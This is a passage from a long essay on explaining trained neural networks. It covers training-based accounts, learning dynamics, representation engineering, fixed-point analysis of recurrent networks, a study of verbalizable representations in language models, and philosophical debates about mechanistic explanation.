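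Lillicrap and Kording's example of balloons is more convincing. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. Nobody could derive these facts from a principle, so a network that knows them has to store them. But the way the network uses them may still be simple, just as looking up a number in a telephone directory is simple even though nobody can shorten the directory much.

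### An intermediate language

Lillicrap and Kording accept that there may be an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks. Their test of its usefulness is whether programmers could use it to write a powerful image classifier or Go player without training it. The two exclusive-or networks pass this test, since their weights were chosen by hand, and a programmer can use the equations for adding angles to work out what a hand-built network for modular addition should compute. In 2019 nobody could do anything similar for image recognition.

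This test is demanding, because a description can help explain one behaviour and still be far too incomplete to replace the network. Knowing about the units in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words helps explain why the network mistook a labelled apple for a phone, but it wouldn't let anyone write CLIP by hand.

Lillicrap and Kording think it is misleading to compare the brain to a gas, as some neuroscientists do when they hope for a mid-level description of it. Physicists can predict much of what a gas does from its temperature and pressure, without tracking every molecule. But the molecules in a gas are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and still show the effects of experiences from early life. Lillicrap and Kording add that a short description couldn't perform the brain's harder tasks, because it couldn't hold what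 the brain has learned about a complicated world. They accept that a simplified model might be useful for something narrower, such as predicting eye movements.

One problem with the argument is that the training code is compact only because it leaves out the data. The same code produces a different network if it runs on different pictures. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that no one could take in a dataset by having every image and label read out, so they describe the short recipe and only point to the data. But one could point to the weights in the same way, since a program that loads them from a file and runs the network is also short. They could reply that the training code gives more leverage, which is a good reason for an engineer to prefer it but a weaker reason to think it explains why a network classified a particular picture as a cat.

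Lillicrap and Kording limit their conclusion to the present. They think people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also consider that only a future superhuman intelligence may manage this, or that it may be impossible, in which case researchers should look for a proof of that. Brains might even be easier to understand than artificial networks, for example if brains are strongly modular.

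### Explanation from general principles

The psychologist Mark Seidenberg defended a similar view in 1993, two years after McCloskey criticised the reading network that Seidenberg built with McClelland. Goldsmith (1998) considered this perhaps the most explicit defence in the debate over connectionism (the use of such networks as models of the mind). Seidenberg distinguished descriptive theories from explanatory ones. A descriptive theory of reading might list the rules readers seem to follow. An explanatory theory would derive the facts about reading from principles that also apply elsewhere, such as how networks of simple units learn from examples. On this view, a network can contribute to a theory of reading even if nobody has listed what it learned about spelling.

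McCloskey could have replied that Seidenberg and McClelland got their results by running a program and observing what it did, not by deriving them from principles. If nobody can say in advance what the principles will lead to, the program is producing the predictions that a theory was supposed to provide.

Blake Richards and colleagues turned the view into a research programme in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), where they proposed studying the brain through its architectures, objectives and learning rules. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, object that this kind of programme gives researchers little guidance. If the details of a computation emerge by themselves during training, researchers can form hypotheses only about design choices, and they have few principles for making those choices. They also find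 it hard to predict how a change in design will affect performance.

This weakens Lillicrap and Kording's claim that we understand the training code. We can know what each line does without knowing what will happen when the code runs. Simon, Kunin and colleagues, who support a theory of training, acknowledge in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that people still train networks with methods they found largely by trial and error. To explain a network's behaviour by its training, we need to be able to work out at least some of the results without running the code.

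### Predicting what training will do

Researchers can do this for some simplified networks. Saxe and colleagues describe work on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU or similar function. The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output, so it multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2. Let s be the correct multiplier and a = w1w2 the one the network currently uses. If training reduces the error ½(s − a)² in very small steps, the weights change at these rates:

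dw1/dt = w2(s − a)

dw2/dt = w1(s − a)

If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and the multiplier changes at the rate

da/dt = (w1² + w2²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a)

Learning is slow at first because a is small. Suppose one network has to learn a strong pattern, s = 3, and another a weak one, s = 1, and both start at a = 0.001. The first reaches half its target at time 1.33, when the second has reached only 1.4 percent of its own. The second reaches half its target at time 3.45. Without the hidden unit, the rate would be s − a, and both networks would reach half their targets at about time 0.69.

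Larger deep linear networks learn many patterns at once, and the strength of each pattern in the data takes the place of s. This helps to explain why deep networks trained on suitably structured data, like children, learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Children distinguish animals from plants before they distinguish roses from daisies, and they make characteristic mistakes as they learn, such as thinking that worms have bones. The equations explain the order of learning from the network's depth, its objective and its data, without assigning a role to any hidden unit.

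The starting weights also affect the structure a network learns. Saxe and colleagues report that when networks start from small weights, the items they treat as similar also have similar internal representations. Networks that start from large weights can behave correctly with idiosyncratic representations. Someone could tell these cases apart from the full training recipe, but not from the architecture and performance alone. This supports the view that training can explain learned structure, at least in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically.

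### A prediction about language models

Thomas McCoy and colleagues applied similar reasoning to much larger networks in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). Language models first learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that the models should therefore do better when the correct answer is probable text, even in tasks where its probability ought to make no difference.

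In one test, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, to decode messages written in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and only 13 percent when it was an improbable one. It also did better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with a shift of 12, which is rare.

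In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models, particularly on rare versions of common tasks. It was still more accurate, and needed less reasoning, when the task or the answer was more probable. Both models are now old, so the size of the effect may be different in current ones.

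McCoy and colleagues predicted this successfully by reasoning from the objective and the data, without needing to look inside the model. But they predicted only which messages would be harder, and could not have derived the figures of 51 and 13 percent. The objective also doesn't explain how the errors happen. GPT-4 might have decoded the letters correctly and then replaced an unlikely word with a likely one, or decoded a few letters and guessed the rest. Either process would make improbable messages harder. Someone trying to fix the problem would want to know which it was, because in the first case the correct letters are already somewhere in the network.

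### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues want a theory of training that makes numerical predictions. They call it "learning mechanics", after the branches of physics that describe how forces move objects. Like the physics of gases, it would mostly describe aggregate quantities rather than individual weights.

One of their examples concerns sharpness, which measures how steeply the error curves as the weights change. When training uses all the data at every step, the sharpness often rises until it reaches 2/η, where η is the step size, then stays at or just above that value. A model with a single weight shows why 2/η is special. If the error is ½λw², where λ is the sharpness, one training step changes w to

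w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

With a step size of 0.1, the critical sharpness is 20. If the sharpness is 19, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so w overshoots zero but ends up closer to it. If the sharpness is 21, each step multiplies w by −1.1, and the overshoots grow. In a real network the error doesn't have such a simple shape, and the growing oscillations push the weights towards a flatter region, which lowers the sharpness. Researchers can explain this self-correction quite well, but they can't explain quantitatively why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

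The law describes learned structure in trained weights, but it doesn't refer to anything the network learns about, such as cats or ciphers. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. They hope that it will become the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology.

Simon and colleagues expect the theory of training and interpretability research to help each other. Theorists have often used very simplified data, and interpretability researchers can give them more realistic phenomena to explain, such as the periodic features that networks learn for arithmetic. In return, a theory of training could establish when the assumptions of interpretability hold, such as the assumption that a circuit occupies an identifiable subset of a network's components. The current programme therefore still leaves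 a role for the search for mechanisms. Simon and colleagues also expect a first-principles account of large language models to take a long time, and hope that theories of smaller pieces will be useful before then.

### From why to how

Lillicrap and Kording suggest that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. In Salmon's terms, this replaces a constitutive question with an etiological one.

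Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, offer the best reply on behalf of those who think design and training explain enough. They agree that how a network works and why it works that way are different questions, but argue that the answer to one can constrain the answer to the other. If a task is so demanding that only one kind of mechanism can do it, we can learn a lot about a network's mechanism from knowing that it does the task. We would also know why it has that mechanism and not another, which we could not learn from a list of its parts.

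Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every system that can do the first can also do the second. The harder task then has at most as many solutions as the easier one, and usually fewer. This is the contravariance principle that Kästner and Crook cite. For example, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories has to meet many more demands than one that distinguishes two shapes on a grey background. Cao and Yamins admit that the principle is a tautology, but they use it to recommend studying networks on hard, realistic tasks, because networks can solve simplified ones in many unrelated ways.

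This advice weakens the evidence from modular addition. If easy tasks allow many solutions, it is no surprise that some networks learned the Clock and others the Pizza, and networks that do harder tasks might vary less.

But having fewer solutions does not make them more alike. If ten solutions to a task are arranged along a line by similarity, and a harder task rules out all but the two at the ends, those two differ as much as any pair did before. Cao and Yamins therefore need evidence that the solutions to hard tasks resemble one another. They point to networks trained only to classify photographs. The activations of these networks predict the responses of neurons in the visual areas of monkeys' brains, and do so better than those of other networks, including untrained and shallower ones.

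Saxe and colleagues are more sceptical of the comparison with brains. They report that the best classifiers explain about 60 percent of the variation in the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area, but that networks much worse at classification explain only 5 percent less. In most visual regions, training improved the predictions by only about 5 to 10 percent. Networks have also confused objects that people and monkeys easily tell apart, such as dogs and guitars. The similarity may therefore owe much to the architecture and the images, and less to the difficulty of the task.

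Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, have since tried to replace the informal principle with theorems. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if multiplying one network's pre-ReLU totals by a fixed matrix and adding constants gives the other's on every input, without losing information. Strong alignment requires individual units to match, apart from their order and scale. Their first theorem applies, under certain conditions, to two networks that are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers. In the earlier layer, the proportion of the first network's units that have a match in the second network is then at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the minimum number of units whose ReLU bends any such network must use to perform the task.

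The proof for ReLU networks relies on the bend at zero. A unit leaves a kink in what the next layer receives if the inputs put the unit's total on both sides of zero and the next layer uses its output. A weak alignment can stretch or rotate the values but cannot remove a kink, so the kinks in the two networks must come from matching units. If a task requires 80 such units and the layer has 100, at least 80 percent must match. If the layer has 1,000 units, the theorem guarantees only 8 percent. The guarantee is therefore strongest for networks barely large enough for their task, whereas practical networks usually have many more parameters than they need to fit their data.

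The theorem also has to assume the weak alignment. No map could turn the hidden totals of exclusive-or network A into those of network B, because A has the same totals for (0,1) and (1,0) and B does not. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that alignment at the last layer spreads back to earlier ones, but again only for minimal networks and sufficiently hard tasks. If their conclusions do apply to real networks, people who look for parts could welcome them, because individual units would then not be an arbitrary way to divide up a layer.

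Even when a task forces a network to develop a particular mechanism, someone still has to find out what it is. In an experiment that Cao and Yamins discuss, Olshausen and Field trained a network to transmit images accurately while using as little activation as possible. Its units came to detect edges, much as neurons in an early visual area of the brain do. The two goals explain why edge detectors are useful, but both discoveries came from looking inside the system. Neuroscientists had found edge detectors in the brain decades earlier by recording from cells, and Olshausen and Field found them by examining what their network had learned.

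Cao and Yamins also accept that some outcomes are accidents. If a task has several very different solutions, the details of a system's history may be the only reason it arrived at one rather than another. Some of the differences between Zhong and colleagues' networks, for example, came from the random starting weights. Adding those weights to the recipe and training again would only produce another copy of the network. A scientist interested in what all such networks have in common can ignore these differences, but they matter to an engineer choosing between two of the networks if the algorithms might fail on different inputs.

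## The case for explaining by patterns across the whole network

Someone can agree with McCloskey that an explanation has to describe what a network has learned, and still doubt that the learned structure divides into separate parts. One unit often responds to several unrelated things, and one property of the input often affects many units. Researchers who take this view study the activity of many units together. They ask which patterns occur, how one pattern leads to the next, and how changing a pattern affects the output.

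Smolensky (1988) gave an influential early statement of the view in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. He argued that the right level for analysing networks, which he called subsymbolic, is below the symbolic level and above the level of nerve cells. Theories at the symbolic level use the concepts people use to describe a task, along with rules for combining them. At the subsymbolic level, a network is a large set of numbers that change together over time and stand for features finer than everyday concepts. A concept is a pattern across many of these features. Although McCarthy came from the symbolic tradition in AI, he found the idea of such a level plausible enough to be worth exploring in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987).

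In a 1987 reply to critics, Smolensky explained what he meant by a pattern. Subtracting a network's pattern for an empty cup from its pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee as it is found in a cup, as a hot brown liquid. Doing the same with a can of coffee and an empty can leaves a pattern for something more like dry granules. The network represents coffee with a family of similar patterns, not a single one that means "coffee" everywhere. A rule that treats coffee as always the same item will therefore describe the network only roughly. Smolensky compared this to the way classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

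### Exact and approximate descriptions

Psychologists had already argued about this in 1985. James McClelland and David Rumelhart had proposed a model of memory in which the same weights store many memories. Donald Broadbent objected that this was a claim about implementation, in Marr's sense. He thought psychological theories describe what memory does, and a system could do the same thing whether it spread each memory over many units or kept it in one place. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that their model belonged to the algorithmic level. They also rejected the assumption that the higher-level theory would stay exactly true whatever the lower-level details.

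Broadbent's picture would require the kind of guarantee that a compiler provides in software. A compiler translates a program into machine code that does exactly what the program specifies, so a programmer can usually ignore the machine code. Training doesn't guarantee that a network follows a rule exactly. If the network follows it only approximately, someone who knows just the rule will be surprised when it fails, and will have to look at a lower level to find out why.

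But an approximate description may still capture everything that matters. Nanda and colleagues approximated their modular-addition network's scores with a sum of five cosines, and the network did better without the part of its scores that the sum left out. To judge whether a higher-level description is good enough, we have to find out what the remainder does in each case.

### The argument from complex systems

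In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a more recent case against the search for parts. Their main argument is that today's AI models are complex systems and should be studied as such. A complex system has a huge number of components with many weak, nonlinear connections, and it has properties that a few of the same components would not have. Scientists usually study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to explain what a person does by adding up every neuron's contribution. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI models are capable because they are complex, and conclude that researchers should begin with a model's large-scale characteristics rather than its neurons and circuits.

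They also compare a model to a driver who has picked one of two equally good parking spaces. The driver usually can't say why, because too many small influences contributed. That a model reasons by steps a person could follow is, they point out, an assumption. (They add that a short explanation of a huge model would leave out the rare cases, and that several interpretability methods have disappointed.)

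People can understand the weather without tracking molecules, but they still explain it by its parts. A sea breeze, for example, forms on a sunny day because the land warms faster than the sea, the air above the land rises, and cooler air flows in from the water. This explanation names bodies of air and describes what each one does. Williams and colleagues make the general point in reply to the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist. Biologists explain organs by cells and cells by molecules, and none of these levels is more mechanistic than the others. The argument from complex systems therefore supports a coarse description, but it doesn't show that the description should avoid parts.

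Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that we learn much less from isolated components than from the organisation between them, because researchers can often remove whole layers of a model and find most of its behaviour unchanged. But the behaviour might also be unchanged because the removed layer matters on only a few inputs, or because other components made up for its loss.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice between neurons, circuits and population-wide patterns as a hypothesis about the particular behaviour being explained. They cite evidence both for and against focusing on single units. In the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, researchers could still work out which task an animal was doing from the activity of many neurons after excluding every neuron selective for the task. In artificial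 networks, a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. But other researchers have found single units in image networks that respond to a recognisable kind of object, and have changed the network's behaviour by manipulating them.

### Finding a direction and using it

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend an alternative, representation engineering, which Andy Zou, Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers using it treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and look for directions in that space that correspond to properties such as honesty.

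To find a direction, researchers write pairs of inputs that differ in the property and match in everything else. They might ask a model to complete the same statement once as an honest person would and once as a liar would. They run both versions, record the activations and subtract one set from the other. Anything the two versions have in common, such as the topic of the statement, mostly cancels. Averaging the differences over many pairs gives the direction. (Zou and colleagues often used a related statistical method, which finds the line along which the differences vary most.)

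Here is a made-up example with two units and two pairs:

| Pair | Honest | Dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | (3, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 5) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) |
| Average | (3.5, 3) | (2, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

Neither unit alone separates the honest cases from the dishonest ones. The first unit is at 3 in a dishonest case and 2 in an honest one, and the second has a similar overlap. The average difference between honest and dishonest cases is the same for both units, so the sum of their activations measures how far a point lies in the direction of that difference. The sums are 6 and 7 in the honest cases, and 3 and 4 in the dishonest ones. A new activation of (4, 0) has a sum of 4 and falls on the dishonest side. Adding the average difference moves it to (5.5, 1.5), whose sum is 7.

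Researchers can do the same to a language model while it writes. They strengthen the property by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations, or weaken it by subtracting one. Hendrycks and Hiscott report using representation engineering to make models more honest and more resistant to attacks, to edit their values, and to remove knowledge that people could use to do harm.

Controlling a behaviour is different from explaining it. People took aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Hu and colleagues separate several steps needed before a direction like this one can explain much. The first is to show that the network uses the information, since researchers can often read out a property that plays no part in the output. If adding the direction changes the model's behaviour, that is evidence of use. The next step is to find out what the direction contributes,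 which the same experiment may not show. A model might become more truthful because its estimate of the facts has changed, or because it is now more likely to report the estimate it already had. Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept this, since they argue that making models safer doesn't require a mechanistic understanding of them.

### A network that stores three bits

David Sussillo and Omri Barak's 2013 study, *Opening the Black Box*, is a better test of whether patterns can explain a network's behaviour, because it accounts for how a network does its task as well as which patterns go with which outputs. They studied recurrent networks, in which the units' activity feeds back into the same units, so earlier activity can affect current activity.

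One of their networks had three inputs and three outputs. Each input occasionally delivered a short pulse of +1 or −1. Each output had to show the sign of the latest pulse on its own input and ignore the other two inputs. The network therefore had to remember three bits, which have eight possible combinations.

Sussillo and Barak treated the activity of all the units at one moment as a single point, the network's state. When there is no input, the weights determine which way the state moves next and how fast. At a fixed point, it doesn't move. They found these points with a computer search that started from many states and adjusted each one to reduce its speed. Then they worked out how the state moves very close to each fixed point. If every small displacement shrinks, the point is stable and the state returns to it. If displacements shrink in some directions and grow in others, it is a saddle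 point, like a mountain pass, where the ground rises on either side and falls away in front and behind.

A hand-made system with a single number x shows how this can store one bit:

dx/dt = x − x³ + u

Here u is the input, which is zero except during a pulse. With no input, x stays constant if it starts at −1, 0 or 1. A small displacement from −1 or 1 shrinks at a rate of twice its size, while a small displacement from 0 grows at a rate equal to its size. So x settles at −1 or 1, the two values of the bit, and 0 is the boundary between them.

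Suppose x is at −1 and a pulse of u = 1 arrives. If the pulse ends after 1 unit of time, x has reached −0.31 and falls back to −1. If it lasts 1.5 units, x has crossed zero and continues to 1 without further input. A pulse weaker than 0.385 never flips the bit, however long it lasts, because somewhere between −1 and 0 the pull back towards −1 is stronger than the pulse.

Three copies of this system store three bits. Each coordinate of a fixed point can be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 27 fixed points, arranged on a cube:

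| Position on the cube | Number of points | Directions in which displacements grow |
|---|---|---|
| Corners | 8 | 0 |
| Middles of edges | 12 | 1 |
| Middles of faces | 6 | 2 |
| Centre | 1 | 3 |

Each corner is a memory, and the midpoint of each edge is a saddle between two memories that differ in one bit. A pulse on the first input pushes the state from (−1, −1, −1) along an edge towards the saddle at (0, −1, −1). Once the state passes the saddle, it moves on to (1, −1, −1). If anything disturbs the other two coordinates, they return to −1.

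Sussillo and Barak found a similar arrangement in their trained network, although nobody had given it three separate memories. It had a stable point for each of the eight combinations and saddle points between neighbouring combinations. The most important saddles had one growing direction, which in a large network leaves a great many shrinking directions. Slightly different states therefore converge on the same route, and the growing direction then takes them to one memory or the other. This explains why the network responds the same way to slightly different pulses, and predicts which pulses will be too weak or too short to change a stored bit.

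The explanation doesn't assign a bit to any unit. If 1,000 units each carried a different mixture of the three coordinates in the hand-made system, all 27 fixed points would still exist, but no unit would store a bit, and disturbing one unit would slightly disturb all three memories.

The task suits this method unusually well, because a network that has to hold a few separate memories needs a few states it can settle into. The method is less suited to transformers. They produce each word by passing activations through a fixed series of layers with different weights, so their activity can't settle within that pass. Explaining a language model by its overall patterns therefore requires another way of finding them.

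### A workspace in language models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for the patterns that a model can put into words, mostly using the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes run separately, and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once. They compared the model with this theory but took no position on whether models have experiences.

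Their method measures what the model would become more likely to say if an activation changed slightly. For a given layer, they compute how a small change in its activations would affect the last layer, both at the same word and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 pieces of text. If h is the activation at that layer and h_final the activation at the last one, the average is

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

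Multiplying J by the matrix that turns last-layer activations into scores for words gives a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Averaging picks out directions that tend to lead to a word across many contexts, not just in one. Gurnee and colleagues call the tool the Jacobian lens. They call the patterns formed by adding a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25, "J-space".

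In one test the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations changed the answer from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap produced the expected answer in 70 percent of trials on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step.

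One pattern could also affect several kinds of answer. Swapping the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 questions of this type, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They failed most often when the original word's pattern was only weakly active.

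Other processing did not depend on these patterns. After reading a passage in Spanish, the model named Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. The model evidently had the information about the language in some other form, which it used for writing.

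This complicates representation engineering. Much as in the honesty example, Gurnee and colleagues also built a direction for each hidden step by averaging activations over prompts that implied that step and subtracting the average over all the steps. Only about 10 to 15 percent of each direction's variance lay in the J-space. Swapping that component changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent. When the researchers stopped the remainder from acting through the J-space, its success rate fell to 6 percent. A direction extracted from contrasting inputs can therefore consist largely of activity that has little effect on the behaviour being studied.

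*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) compares these results with the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, expect the brain to broadcast information through special neurons with long connections. They note that the model has no such specialised units. Its J-space consists of patterns in ordinary units that also carry everything else.

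This fits the view that localised parts are the wrong target, but other results fit it less well. The patterns behave like a workspace only in a band of layers, from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model, and some attention heads specialise in passing them from one word to another. In one experiment, researchers added a concept to the model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought. Removing the 1 percent of heads that were best at relaying J-space patterns reduced the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 percent, while removing random sets of the same size did not reduce it. So although the contents of the workspace are patterns across many units, the model moves them with components that researchers can locate.

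Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the lens. It has directions only for items in the vocabulary, so a concept that takes several words shows up in pieces or not at all. It can reveal that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, but not how the model relates them. Some of its results make no sense to a reader, and nobody knows yet what brings a concept into the J-space.

In his contribution to the same commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports that he replicated the main claims on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He distinguishes between finding the variables a model uses and finding the algorithm that computes them, and says the lens finds the variables. In the example of the web-spinning animal, it shows that the model arrives at "spider" before "8" and that "8" depends on "spider", but not how the model gets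 from one to the other.

### Whether a pattern can be part of a mechanism

Philosophers had a similar argument about dynamical models, which use equations to describe how a system changes over time. Their standard example concerns two fingers. If people move their index fingers in alternation and gradually speed up, at some point the fingers switch to moving in step. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this in 1985 with an equation for φ, the difference in phase between the fingers:

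dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Moving in step corresponds to φ = 0, and alternation to φ = 180 degrees. A small displacement from alternation changes at a rate of (a − 4b) times its size. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the factor is −1, so the displacement shrinks and alternation is stable. Moving faster lowers b relative to a. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the factor is +0.2, so the displacement grows and the fingers switch to moving in step, which is still stable.

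Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein argued in 2008 that a model like this is a real explanation. It doesn't list parts of the brain, but it predicts when the switch will happen and what would happen at other speeds. They thought that dividing up a system may not be a useful way to understand it when its parts affect one another strongly and nonlinearly.

David Kaplan and Carl Craver replied in 2011 that prediction isn't enough, because a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. They require a model's variables, and the dependencies between them, to match the actual mechanism. The finger equation doesn't meet this requirement, because its one variable, φ, describes the behaviour that needs explaining, and the equation doesn't specify what in the body or brain makes φ change.

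The three-bit network does much better by this standard. Sussillo and Barak's variables are the activities of the network's own units, and their equations contain its own weights. A fixed point is a fact about how the components are organised rather than a component itself, and Kaplan and Craver's requirement allows such facts. Chemero and Silberstein could also claim the result, because the explanation relies on stable points and saddles and assigns no unit a separate function. The units are the parts of the mechanism and the cube describes what they do together, so one can count the explanation as mechanistic without accepting that every mechanism has localised parts of intermediate size.

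Directions for honesty or spiders meet the requirement less fully. They correspond to real activity in the network, and swapping one for another shows that the output depends on them. But the steps between "spider" and "8" are unknown, a gap like the unspecified arrows Machamer, Darden and Craver warned about. Filling that gap would require tracing what the later layers do with the pattern.

These patterns lie between architecture and behaviour. The wiring of a recurrent network doesn't contain eight memories until training gives the weights suitable values. Its outputs don't show whether the memories are stable either. Suppose a network stores a bit as x = 1 but loses 0.1 percent of x per unit of time. After 10 units x is still 0.99, so a test of that length wouldn't reveal the problem. After 693 units x has fallen to half, and even a little noise might eventually flip the bit. Examining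 how the state changes would reveal the drift at once.

The disagreement with people who look for components is therefore narrower than it seems. Kästner and Crook already count distributed patterns of activation as parts. If a "part" can be a direction with its own causal role, the pattern for "spider" is a good candidate, and both sides can accept Gurnee and colleagues' experiments as evidence about parts. The two sides still disagree about whether these causal roles belong to identifiable groups of units, heads or layers.

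Observing a stable pattern can't settle that, as an experiment with mice that Hu and colleagues describe shows. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts what it will do. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. That result alone looks like a network returning to a stable point. But when they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. The contrast indicated that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. The pattern across the whole population was real, and it depended on two partly redundant parts that the researchers found only by silencing them separately and together.

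## The case that the right level depends on the question

Anyone who has a copy of a trained network can list every operation that leads from an input to its output. In the exclusive-or network A, given the input (0.5, 0.5), the first hidden unit adds 0.5 and 0.5 and passes on 1. The second adds 0.5 and 0.5, subtracts 1 and passes on 0. The output is 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. This list includes everything that affects the result, and anyone can find out what a weight contributes by changing it and recalculating. The same kind of list exists for a language model, but it is longer. One might therefore object that the weights and operations already explain everything a network does, so nobody needs a coarser description.

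This objection is harder to answer for networks than for brains. Neuroscientists have to describe the brain in terms of cells and areas because nobody can calculate what an animal will do from the positions of its atoms. But a computer calculates what a network will do from its weights every time the network runs. A model that uses each of its 100 billion weights once per word needs about 200 billion multiplications and additions per word. A person doing one a second would take more than 6,000 years, but suitable computers finish in a fraction of a second and could record every step.

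Pluralists, who hold that the right level of description depends on the question, reply that the list is more useful for some questions than others. It is ideal for working out what network A outputs at (0.3, 0.4). But suppose someone wants to know which inputs make A output 1. A outputs the sum of its inputs, s, when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is larger, so the answer is every pair of inputs that adds up to 1. One can derive this from the weights alone, but the derivation ends with a statement about s, which is the sort of coarser description that is unnecessary according to the objection.

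### Mechanisms inside mechanisms

Craver's account of levels supports the pluralists. A neuron's firing may be a single step in a neuroscientist's explanation of how an animal remembers a route, and the opening of channels in the neuron's membrane explains the firing. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, calls this the cascade view. Each level has its own phenomenon to explain, and a lower-level account doesn't replace the one above it. In network A, the count and the excess explain the output, while the weights explain why the first hidden unit counts.

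Williams and colleagues use this picture to criticise interpretability researchers who talk of finding a network's "true" features or carving it at its joints. Such phrases assume that a network has one natural set of parts, whatever anyone wants to explain. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, rewrite a network's activations as sums of features from a learned list, and the experimenter's settings affect how long and fine-grained the list is. Researchers often take this as a sign that they haven't found the real features yet. Williams and colleagues question whether there is one real set to find. Biologists don't treat one level as the correct one, and the best division of a network for controlling its outputs may not be the best for detecting deception.

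The comparison with biology has a limit. Organisms are made of cells and cells of molecules, so accounts of the three fit inside one another. But two lists of features for the same layer of a network may overlap without either fitting inside the other. In that case, the fact that mechanisms nest is no reason to accept both.

### Stating what needs explaining

In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack, Craver and colleagues think that much of the disagreement about explanation comes from people asking different questions. They are concerned with networks as models of the brain, but their advice also applies to explaining the networks themselves. They recommend that researchers define "explanation", specify the phenomenon, and state which features of a model are meant to explain it. They also suggest asking who needs to understand the model, and how much explanatory information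 it carries rather than whether it explains.

Their example is the action potential, the electrical pulse that a neuron fires. Explaining it may require a model of the structure of the membrane's channels, equations for the voltage across the membrane, and a model of how that voltage changes over time. Each provides only part of the information needed for the explanation.

CLIP's training data, a map of the important regions of the picture, and the units that respond to both words and pictures likewise each explain part of its mistake over the labelled apple. People who favour one of these explanations needn't reject the others. But this doesn't settle every dispute, because two people can agree on exactly which output they want to explain and still disagree about how detailed the explanation should be.

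### Four models of a neuron

Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have no principle for settling that disagreement. She considers a neuron's capacity to release neurotransmitters (signalling molecules) at one end when neurotransmitters reach the other, and describes four models of it:

- The textbook model describes channels opening, sodium rushing in, and a wave of further openings travelling along the cell until calcium enters and triggers the release.
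- The vibration model mentions a slight trembling of the membrane that always accompanies the arrival of neurotransmitters but has no effect on what follows.
- The quarter-neuron model cuts the cell into four large chunks. Neurotransmitters change the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases its own.
- The atomic model follows every atom.

All four describe organised parts that change over time and lead from the input to the output, but only the textbook model seems to be a good explanation. The vibration model presents a correlation as a cause, and experimenters can rule out that error in a network by intervening. The other two bad models are harder to exclude, because everything in them is true and causal.

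Craver requires a real component to be detectable in several independent ways, open to manipulation, present under normal conditions and stable in its properties. Franklin-Hall replies that a quarter of a neuron meets all four criteria. It also passes the test of mutual manipulability, because damaging the quarter changes what the neuron does, and exposing the neuron to neurotransmitters changes what the quarter does.

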